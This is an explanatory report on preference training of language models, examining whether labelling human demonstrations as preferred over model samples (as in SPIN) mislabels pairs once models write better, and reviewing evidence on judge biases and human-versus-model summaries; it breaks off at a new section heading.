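# When a Language Model Writes Better Than the Human Demonstrations It Is Trained to Prefer

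## Why human demonstrations are marked as preferred

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the text. Developers turn the model into a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions. A model that has only been pretrained does this unreliably, because the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question.

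Post-training usually begins with demonstrations, which are responses that crowdworkers or subject experts write to show the model what a good answer looks like. Some developers then also pair each demonstration with the model's own response to the same prompt, label the demonstration as better, and train the model on that label without checking it. This saves a lot of money and does little harm while people write better than the model, but once the model writes better than they do, the label trains it towards the worse answer.

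### How training uses demonstrations and comparisons

Much later work copies or simplifies a pipeline from OpenAI, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The next step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training the model to raise the probability of given responses to given prompts. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

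$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response in the dataset, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters, and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability the model gives to the whole response. That probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. In *Llama 2*, which describes a family of Meta's open models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set the loss to zero on the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns only from the response.

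SFT only trains a model to imitate its demonstrations. The loss is lowest when the model produces responses in the same proportions as the people who wrote the data. It has no term that penalizes bad responses, so a careless demonstration counts as much as a careful one. Touvron and colleagues note that even proficient annotators' writing varies a good deal in quality, and that the model also learns from their poor work.

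To collect comparisons, an annotator looks at several responses to one prompt, normally all from models, and says which is better. Each judgement gives a preference pair, consisting of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The contractors at OpenAI ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Comparing is easier than writing, and people can judge prose that they could not have produced. At Meta, Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 but gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons, about fifty for each demonstration. The judgements are noisy, though, and the OpenAI contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

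In the InstructGPT pipeline the comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Its loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the chosen response, an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

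Running all this is laborious, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They start from the known solution to the penalised problem. The best possible model takes the probabilities of a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ (normally a frozen copy of the SFT model), multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log (p/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. That quantity cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and a subtraction is all that the reward-model loss needs. So the language model can double as its own reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on the pairs with the loss

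$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each logarithm measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began, and is positive for a rise and negative for a fall. The difference between them measures how far the chosen response has gained on the rejected one. The factor $\beta$ controls how much the probabilities must shift to make the loss small. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift is enough, so the model stays near the reference. The outer $-\log\sigma$ is the same penalty as in the reward-model loss.

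The gradient gives the direction in which training moves the parameters. One term raises the probability of $y_w$, another lowers the probability of $y_l$, and a weight multiplies both. The weight is $\sigma$ applied to the difference between the rejected response's implied reward and the chosen one's, so it is large when the model's current ranking contradicts the label. At the first step the model equals its reference, so every implied reward is zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. No part of the gradient measures the quality of the texts, so all the information about which response is better comes from the choice of which to call $y_w$.

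### Skipping the comparison

In the usual recipe for DPO, described by Rafailov and colleagues, annotators choose between two responses sampled from the SFT model for each prompt. A developer who has finished SFT already has a set of prompts with a good response to each, and sampling from the model takes only computing time. The developer can therefore pair each demonstration with a sample and label the demonstration as chosen, which produces a preference pair for every prompt without annotators. This report calls such a pair a demonstration-over-sample pair.

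DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten demonstrations, by generating text that is "presumed to be inferior to expert demonstrations". Since the model can produce any number of samples per prompt, a handful of emails can grow into a large preference dataset. Shaikh and colleagues justify the presumption by defining the expert as whoever gets the highest average reward, so no model can have a higher average. But they acknowledge that their comparisons derive from policies (whole ways of responding), not from individual examples. An expert with the better average can still write the worse response to many prompts.

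Treating human demonstrations as the best available responses is fairly natural in DITTO, because the reward is one person's taste and the demonstrations are that person's own emails. It is much less natural when a crowdworker answers a stranger's question about tax law.

The method that applied the shortcut at the scale of an SFT dataset is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced. It runs as a loop:

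1. Take a model that has been through SFT, along with the prompts and responses of the SFT dataset.
2. Sample a response $y'$ from the current model for each prompt.
3. Pair $y'$ with the dataset's response $y$ to the same prompt, with $y$ as chosen and $y'$ as rejected.
4. Train the model on these pairs, with a frozen copy of the current model as the reference.
5. Make the result the new current model, and go back to sampling.

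In the code that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) published with the method, each training record has two fields, "real" and "generated". The pipeline assigns each text to a field based only on where it came from and never compares the two texts.

The loss at iteration $t+1$, with $\theta_t$ for the parameters of the current model, is

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

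Since $\log(1+e^{-z}) = -\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the dataset's response as $y_w$, the model's sample as $y_l$, and the previous round's model as the reference.

What differs is everything around the formula. DPO needs a dataset of judged pairs, while SPIN needs only the SFT data. DPO keeps one reference throughout and trains once. SPIN replaces the reference after every round, so the reward it implies is always relative to the last version of the model, which is how *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) restates the method. Chen and colleagues also describe a different aim. They present SPIN as a game in which the new model learns to tell dataset responses from the old model's responses, and they prove that under suitable conditions training settles only when the two are indistinguishable. (Their theory allows other decreasing, convex functions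 for $\ell$, and the resemblance to DPO depends on picking this one.)

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dataset. They drew 50,000 prompts from that dataset and trained on 50,000 pairs at iteration 0. From iteration 1 on, they also kept the previous iteration's pairs, so each iteration used 100,000. Benchmark scores rose over the four iterations, by less each time.

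The preferred text in SPIN's experiments came from UltraChat, whose builders produced its dialogues with OpenAI's Turbo models, although Chen and colleagues call it "human-annotated" throughout. The rejected text came from a much smaller open model. The preference labels were therefore probably more accurate than they would have been if crowdworkers had written the preferred answers, but SPIN's results are only indirect evidence about text that people wrote.

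Labelling by source is still common, though in current open pipelines a model often writes the chosen text too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, bases its preference tuning on "delta learning", the idea that the quality gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs the chosen text comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected text from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. A GPT judge labelled another 125,000 pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also labels by source, strictly according to the size of the generating model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers had a language model insert errors into SFT responses for the image-handling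 part of Llama 3 and used the damaged copies as rejected.

In all of these cases, the developers control the gap in quality between the two responses. A response with a deliberate mistake stays worse than the original however good the trained model gets, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model does not improve while the larger model's answers are in use. In a demonstration-over-sample pair, however, the rejected response comes from the model being trained, so the gap can shrink as training improves that model.

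### When the assumption held, and when it stops holding

The shortcut works only if the demonstration is better than the model's response on nearly every prompt. For weak models, that was a reasonable assumption. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT, made up information 41% of the time on tasks where the answer should rely only on a text in the prompt. Their contractors also rated its outputs lowest of all the models compared. Almost any competent person would do better. Chen and colleagues report that even after SFT there was "a persistent quality gap" between the dataset's responses and their model's.

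They illustrate the gap with a question about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The dataset's response begins by disclaiming access to current data, then says that buses have historically been the most popular and that the city has a good network of trains and taxis. The model's sample at iteration 0 states that 55% of commuters use cars, 23% public transport, 12% bikes and 10% walk. The figures add up nicely to 100 and come from nowhere in particular. Chen and colleagues call them potential hallucinations, meaning fluent statements without a basis in fact. Here the label looks right, at least on candour. (Whether cars or buses really carry more of the city's commuters is a separate matter, and the example does not settle it.)

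After one round of training, the model answers the same question differently. It writes that it lacks the latest statistics, names public transport, including buses, trains and ferries, as the most popular form according to earlier reports, and adds remarks on cycling, walking and private cars. It no longer gives percentages. Chen and colleagues note that the new answer is closer to the reference and more detailed. But the next iteration pairs this answer with the same reference and again labels it as rejected. Although this labeling earlier trained the model to stop quoting dubious statistics, it now penalizes an answer that a reader might well prefer.

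Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, turn this worry into a general objection to SPIN. Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. To mark the demonstration as chosen is to claim that it is the better response, and nobody has compared the two.
2. When the model is strong, that claim is false for a good share of prompts.
3. On those prompts the loss works as usual, so it lowers the probability of the better response and raises the probability of the worse one.
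4. Every iteration draws fresh samples from the latest model and labels them the same way, so the errors keep coming, and the damage appears in later rounds as gains that fade and scores that fall.

To show that the labels are often false, Yang and colleagues repeated the SPIN procedure and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each round's samples against the dataset's responses. In every iteration, it rated about 30% of the samples as equal to or better than the dataset's responses. One prompt asks for a thorough review of a recently bought item of clothing. The dataset's response is "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them," while the model being trained wrote a detailed review of a blue blouse. Someone who takes the prompt as a writing exercise will prefer the review, though the refusal is true.

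The 30% figure is less reliable than it looks because it counts ties as errors, relies on a language model's judgment, and again uses UltraChat for the "human-annotated" responses. It also stays roughly level across iterations, though it should rise if the model were steadily overtaking its references. Yang and colleagues offer a second reason for the stalled progress, unrelated to wrong labels. After the first iteration, the model's samples hardly change from round to round, so it has little new to learn from. A drop in scores at a late iteration therefore doesn't by itself show that the labels are at fault.

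## What it means for a model's response to be better

A demonstration-over-sample pair is mislabelled when the model's response to that one prompt is better than the demonstration. People who say a model "surpasses" human writers often mean something else, such as that it has a higher average score on a benchmark, wins more votes from readers, satisfies experts, or gives more correct answers. Any of these can be true without the others, and some have little bearing on whether the labels are correct.

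### A higher average or a better response

In a hypothetical example, a judge who never errs scores responses to ten prompts from 1 to 10. Each human demonstration scores 7. Three models answer the same prompts.

| Model | Its scores | Average | Prompts where it beats the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 on three prompts, 5 on seven | 5.9 | 30% |
| B | 10 on three prompts, 6 on seven | 7.2 | 30% |
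| C | 8 on seven prompts, 3 on three | 6.5 | 70% |

Model A's responses are worse than the human demonstrations on average but better on three of the ten prompts, so a developer who always marks the demonstration as chosen mislabels those three pairs. Model B's responses are better than the demonstrations on average, but it also has three mislabelled pairs. Model C's responses are worse on average because three of them are very bad, but the other seven are better than the demonstrations, so seven of its ten pairs are mislabelled. Someone who knew only the averages would expect B to have the most mislabelled pairs.

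Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the per-prompt claim as a function $G(x,A,B)$, which is 1 if response $A$ to prompt $x$ is truly better than response $B$ and 0 otherwise. The win rate is the average of $G$ over prompts. With the model's sample $y'$ in the first place and the demonstration $y$ in the second, that average is the quantity that matters for training on source labels:

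$$\text{share of mislabelled pairs} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[G(x,y',y)\big].$$

$G$ counts a demonstration that is slightly worse than the model's response the same as one that is much worse, so a 30% share of worse demonstrations could do a lot of harm or only a little.

Real models are uneven in the same way. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares 37 models with one fixed opponent, Llama-3.1-405B, on a benchmark of 4,258 prompts in 11 task categories. A 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with no training beyond SFT had an expected win rate of 23.6% overall (a tie counts as half a win), but 4.0% on summarization and 95.1% on open questions such as whether tomatoes contain MSG.

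The 95.1% is partly a result of how HREF scores responses. For open questions, HREF picks whichever response is closer to a human-written answer, using a program that turns texts into vectors and compares them. The finished Tülu 3 model, which went through more training after SFT, wins more often than the SFT model overall (42.3%) but much less often on open questions (58.3%). SFT had probably taught the model to write like the human references, and later training moved it away from them. Some apparent wins therefore reflect similarity to the references rather than better responses.

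### Better for which readers

Let $p(x)$ be the share of readers who would pick the model's response to prompt $x$ over the demonstration. By majority rule, the model's response is better if $p(x)$ is above one half. Studies usually pool the votes from all prompts, and a pooled figure of 55% for the model fits very different data. If readers split 55 to 45 on every prompt, every label that prefers the demonstration is wrong by majority rule, though only by a small margin. If readers always agree with each other and the model wins on 55 of 100 prompts, the other 45 labels are correct.

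Readers often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of model responses. Annotators seriously disagreed on 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while outright errors contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. In one pair that differs in length, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a reader could prefer either without being mistaken.

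Reward models hide cases where readers see no clear winner. Zhang and colleagues found that on pairs most annotators had called a tie, a strong public reward model still gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.76, compared with 0.84 on pairs where no annotator dissented from the majority. A developer who treats such scores as readers' judgments will find a clear winner on nearly every prompt, whether or not readers would.

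Creative writing is a hard test because there is no right answer to look up and trained readers want different things than other readers do. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers compared one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and picked the one they thought was better written. The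 28 writers served as expert readers (nobody judged their own excerpt), and 516 college-educated people from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific served as general readers.

The table gives the odds ratios for writing quality. Above 1, readers favoured the AI text; below 1, the human text.

| Readers | Prompted models | Models fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General | 1.82 | 5.42 |

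When the AI text comes from prompted models, experts mostly prefer the human text and general readers mostly prefer the AI text, even though both groups judge the same excerpts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper from the same project, experts chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of the prompted cases and the AI excerpt in the rest, more than a sixth of the total. In their written reasons, general readers mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, whereas experts wrote about narrative voice, syntax and the inner life of the characters.

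After fine-tuning, readers favoured the AI text on average, with experts having an estimated 58% chance of picking it and general readers 70%. This is a real win over skilled writers, but the fine-tuned models had learned from the published books, so the study compared a model trained on excellent human prose with somewhat less celebrated human prose. The result also varied by author. Each model produced a single excerpt, so an author here is much like one prompt. With all readers pooled, the median win rate for quality across the 30 authors was 67%, but the AI won no more than half the comparisons for two authors, and its lead was distinguishable from chance for only 21.

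Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much readers agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. So the general readers' preference for AI text is closer to a small majority on each pair than to a large majority on some pairs. Most of these readers would disagree with a label that marks the human text as chosen, but many would agree with it.

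### How each instrument errs

Researchers usually use crowd ratings to estimate what most readers prefer. For *HREF*, Lyu and colleagues had 16 screened annotators compare 1,752 pairs of model responses, with four judgments per pair and about three minutes for each. One annotator's choice matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, while random choice would have matched 48.2% (ties were possible). Agreement was highest, at 71.9%, on questions about a supplied text, where answers are easy to check, and fell to 59.5% on open questions. Always picking the shorter response to an open question matched the majority 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than an individual annotator did.

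Random errors of this kind do not cancel out when one counts mislabelled pairs. Suppose the model truly wins on 10% of the prompts and a rater judges each comparison correctly 80% of the time. The rater will correctly credit the model with wins on 8% of the prompts and mistakenly credit it with wins on another 18%, for a total of 26%. Noise pulls estimates towards one half, which is another reason to be careful with the 30% figure that Yang and colleagues reported for SPIN.

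Expert ratings are more consistent, at least in the creative-writing study, where the experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67 on the fine-tuned excerpts. But experts are few and expensive, and their training influences their judgments. The 28 experts in that study had also written the human excerpts, and in the prompted condition they may have judged some writing to be good because it shared the habits of their own programmes.

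Checking answers comes closest to measuring an outcome. Roytburg and colleagues, for example, ran programs against tests and compared mathematical answers with a key by exact match. Such checks determine correctness without relying on anyone's taste, but they require tests or an answer key, and they cannot rank two correct responses even when one has a much better explanation. Exact matching can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. For medical advice, the outcome is what happens to the patient, which neither an answer key nor a reader's impression measures. A reader may well prefer a warm, fluent answer that leaves the patient worse advised.

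Older automatic metrics compare a response with a reference text. ROUGE counts overlapping words and phrases, and embedding methods compare vectors that represent each text's meaning. In the HREF experiment, ROUGE matched the human majority 60.3% of the time and embedding methods 62.5%. These metrics cannot show that a model has overtaken the human demonstration when the demonstration is the reference, because it then gets a perfect score that no other text can beat.

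LLM judges are cheap enough to compare every pair in a training set, and the best of them do about as well as a single annotator. In the HREF experiment, Llama-3.1-70B matched the majority 66.2% of the time. But LLM judges' errors are more systematic, most plainly because their verdicts can depend on the order of the texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models two summaries of a news article in both orders. GPT-4 changed its verdict in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Averaging over both orders removes the bias towards one position, but it also moves the result towards 50%. For example, a judge that always chose the first text would make half the pairs in any dataset appear mislabelled.

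Earlier work had found that LLM judges strongly prefer longer responses. Lyu and colleagues tested this on pairs they had balanced so that half the sampled responses were longer than the baseline model's and half were shorter. They measured each judge's length bias by subtracting how often it chose the shorter response from how often it chose the longer one. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest gap of the four judges, and its gap shrank to 1.4% when it was also given a human-written answer. So length bias depends on the judge. The human annotators, if anything, preferred shorter responses. Always choosing the shorter response matched the human majority 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.1% for always choosing the longer one.

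### Judges and model-written text

One side of a demonstration-over-sample pair is always the model's own text, so the worrying bias is a preference for text simply because a model wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles with human-written summaries from each of two news datasets and had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write summaries of them. Each model then chose between its own summary and another. All three favoured their own, most strongly against the human summary. Fine-tuning made the models better at recognizing their own text, and they favoured it more as their recognition improved.

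If two models each prefer their own summaries to the other's 60% of the time, at least one of them is biased, whichever writes better. This test doesn't work for human summaries, because the people who wrote them don't judge the comparisons. The models' large preference for their own summaries over the human ones may therefore be partly bias and partly a fair judgment of quality.

Later studies found other explanations for much of this self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favour themselves more, largely because their answers are better. Harmful self-preference persisted mostly on items the judge itself had got wrong. Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether even those cases depend on the judge's own text. Where a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, they replaced it with an equally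 bad answer from another model and measured how often the judge chose it. On average, this reproduced 89.6% of the measured self-preference, which came mostly from the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored all ten sets of picks. Seven gave their own picks higher average marks. The difference was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after controls for the quality of the picks and the severity of each judge, and with two judges that barely used the scale excluded. Yet telling a judge that a selection was "your own", truthfully or not, raised its marks by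 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with telling it that the selection was another language model's.

Self-preference still varies between judges. *UDA* (2025) compares each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of other judges, and reports self-preference from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. So a developer can't correct for self-preference with a single constant, and some judges need a correction in the opposite direction.

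A preference for model text in general is a different matter, and the evidence for it is stronger. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five models wrote their own versions, for the products from a list of facts extracted from the human text. Left alone, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals, so the researchers told them roughly how many words to write. The same five models then acted as shopping or research assistants and chose one item from each pair, seeing both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six per dataset, made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. These are the shares that went to the model-written text:

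| Items | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-4 text: LLMs | GPT-3.5 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

If these were training pairs with the human text marked as chosen, LLM judges would disagree with the label on the GPT-4 product descriptions 89% of the time, and people would disagree 36% of the time. The human sample is tiny, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. They also asked which product to buy or which paper to include, which is not quite the same as asking which text is better. Still, a 53-point gap is hard to attribute to a few unusual research assistants. The gaps in the other rows are smaller, and in two of those rows people also mostly chose GPT-4's text.

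Using a judge from a different company than the model in training may do little to avoid the problem, since the two models could have nearly the same taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the same data to estimate how much more often a model chose its own text than one would expect, given how attractive that text was to all five models and how much that judge liked model text in general. The difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), and the data would very probably have revealed an effect of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he says the question bears on his business, though the counts he used are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current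 judges is uncertain.

### A reference is different from an opponent

Human text can improve an LLM judge's verdicts even if the judge underrates that text. In *HREF*, Lyu and colleagues gave judges a human-written answer to consult when comparing two model responses. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%. Human answers helped more than answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. Llama-3.1-70B's agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text, presumably because the reference showed which answer was correct, but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

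When Lyu and colleagues instead asked the same judges to compare a model's response directly with the human one, every judge strongly preferred the model's. They attribute this to a preference for the style of model text, which could lead a judge to overlook correctness. They conclude that human answers work far better as added context than as the sole standard of comparison. Source labelling, as in SPIN, uses them as the sole standard.

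Their explanation is plausible and fits the product descriptions, but the experiment can't confirm it. The annotators saw the two model responses but not the human answer, so no person evaluated the comparisons that the judges decided in the models' favor. Some of those verdicts may be correct. To find out how many, people who can tell which answer is better would have to compare the demonstrations with the models' responses.

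## Evidence that models have overtaken the people who write demonstrations

Researchers have compared model text with human text most often in summarization, where a judge can check both versions against the same source. Models won some of these comparisons and people won others, depending heavily on who wrote the human summaries, what they wrote them for and how much time they had.

### Reddit users' own summaries

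Many people who write a long post on Reddit, a discussion site, add a summary of a sentence or two headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used these summaries as demonstrations. The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained some models only to imitate the users' summaries, and trained others on people's comparisons of summaries as well, as InstructGPT later did. Hired labellers read each post and chose between a model's summary and the user's own.

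Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of an imitation-only model ten times its size 43% of the time. A comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both, partly because it wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered its score by about five points, to about 65%. Labellers also rated summaries on a seven-point scale, and gave full marks to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries and 23% of the users'.

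For a developer who labels by source, the 43% is an uncomfortable number. The imitation-only model lost to the Reddit users on average, yet marking the user's summary as chosen every time would have mislabelled about four pairs in ten, going by the labellers' votes. Allowing for the labellers' errors changes this only a little. They agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. If every judge picks the better summary with the same probability $a$ and errs independently of the others, two judges agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, so 77% agreement puts $a$ at about 0.87. An observed win rate $w$ then corresponds to a true win rate of

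$$\frac{w-(1-a)}{2a-1},$$

which turns 43% into 40% and 65% into 70%. (Real judges err more often on close pairs, so the correction is rough.)

However, writing better summaries than Reddit users is not much evidence that a model would outperform writers whom a developer has hired and instructed. One user asks for advice before his first ever date and mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years without any actual dating. His own summary opens "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which most readers would misunderstand. The 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote that he was going on his first ever date, would cycle to the beach and wanted tips on what to do and bring. The user knew his own story better than any model could, but he was writing a quick line for a forum.

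### Published news summaries and paid freelancers

The two standard datasets of news summaries also contain text that people wrote for some other purpose. In CNN/DailyMail, the "summary" is the set of bullet-point highlights that the news site printed with the article. In XSUM, it is the bold opening of a BBC story, which the dataset's builders cut from the article. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate these references alongside summaries from ten language models, using 100 articles from each dataset and three raters per summary. Raters considered only 37% of the BBC openings faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. For CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 84% for the highlights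 and 99% for Instruct Davinci.

Many of the BBC openings probably failed because they contained facts that the rest of the story did not repeat. The weakness of the CNN/DailyMail highlights is that they don't read as a connected paragraph. One set, for an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag, starts with "Rare tote", doesn't name the brand until its last word, and never gives the price. Stiennon and colleagues had run into the same problem three years earlier, when their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article to the dataset's summary of it.

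A model can also pick up the faults of bad references without being trained on them. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues put five XSUM references in Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, the share of faithful summaries fell from 97% to 77%.

The researchers hired six freelancers through Upwork to write summaries for comparison with the model's. All had experience with blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions, and they had written the best summaries in a trial with five articles. Three of them summarized each of 100 articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The researchers paid $4 per summary and estimated that one took 12 to 15 minutes, which comes to between $16 and $20 an hour. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words, and it wrote about 50.

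This is a much fairer comparison because the freelancers were attempting the task that the raters judged. A news site's highlights only have to tempt a reader into the article, and a BBC opening only has to lead into the next sentence. The freelancers had to write a summary that made sense alone. They also had the whole article, including the opening that XSUM removes, and they wrote to the same length as the model, so raters could not simply reward whichever text had more room. With these changes, most of the model's lead disappeared:

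| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelancers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues then gave annotators 100 pairs, each with a freelancer's summary and the model's, without saying which was which. Overall, the annotators liked the two equally, but they barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on much the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.07. Individual annotators leaned consistently towards the freelancers or the model. One annotator had also been one of the writers and had paraphrased heavily. That annotator still chose the model 57% of the time, although the model's copied passages averaged 12 words and the freelancers' about 2.

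Marking the freelancer's summary as chosen in all of those pairs would teach the model a preference that about half of the annotators' judgments contradict. The main effect would be to teach the model to paraphrase more. No single label would be badly wrong, since none of the pairs has a stable majority preference.

Tests with news-site references kept producing larger wins. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five kinds of summary: single news stories, several stories at once, dialogues, program code, and news in one language with the summary in another. They gathered 50 items for each kind, all newer than the models' training data so that the models could not have seen the answers. Two graduate students per task compared every pair of summaries, and the models beat the human summaries on all five tasks. But Pu and colleagues built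 their human summaries as the older datasets did, from sources such as the Daily Mail's website. For the cross-language task, they ran the English references through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the output.

Pu and colleagues also had annotators count sentences containing hallucinations. They found 62 in the human summaries of multiple news stories and 5 in GPT-4's. The counts were 46 and 9 for code summaries, and 15 and 16 for cross-language summaries. Most of the human errors in the news and code summaries were claims that the source did not contain, which the annotators counted as hallucinations whether or not they were true.

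A similar doubt applies to a small test on scientific papers, reported in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024). Evaluators saw the abstracts of 30 papers, each with one human summary taken from a peer review and two model summaries. The model summaries received 83% of the votes for best summary, but random voting would have given them 67%, since they were two of the three candidates. The paper explicitly makes no claim that model summaries are superior, which seems right given that the test covered only 30 papers and the human summaries were written as part of reviews.

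### Llama 2 and the "gold standard"

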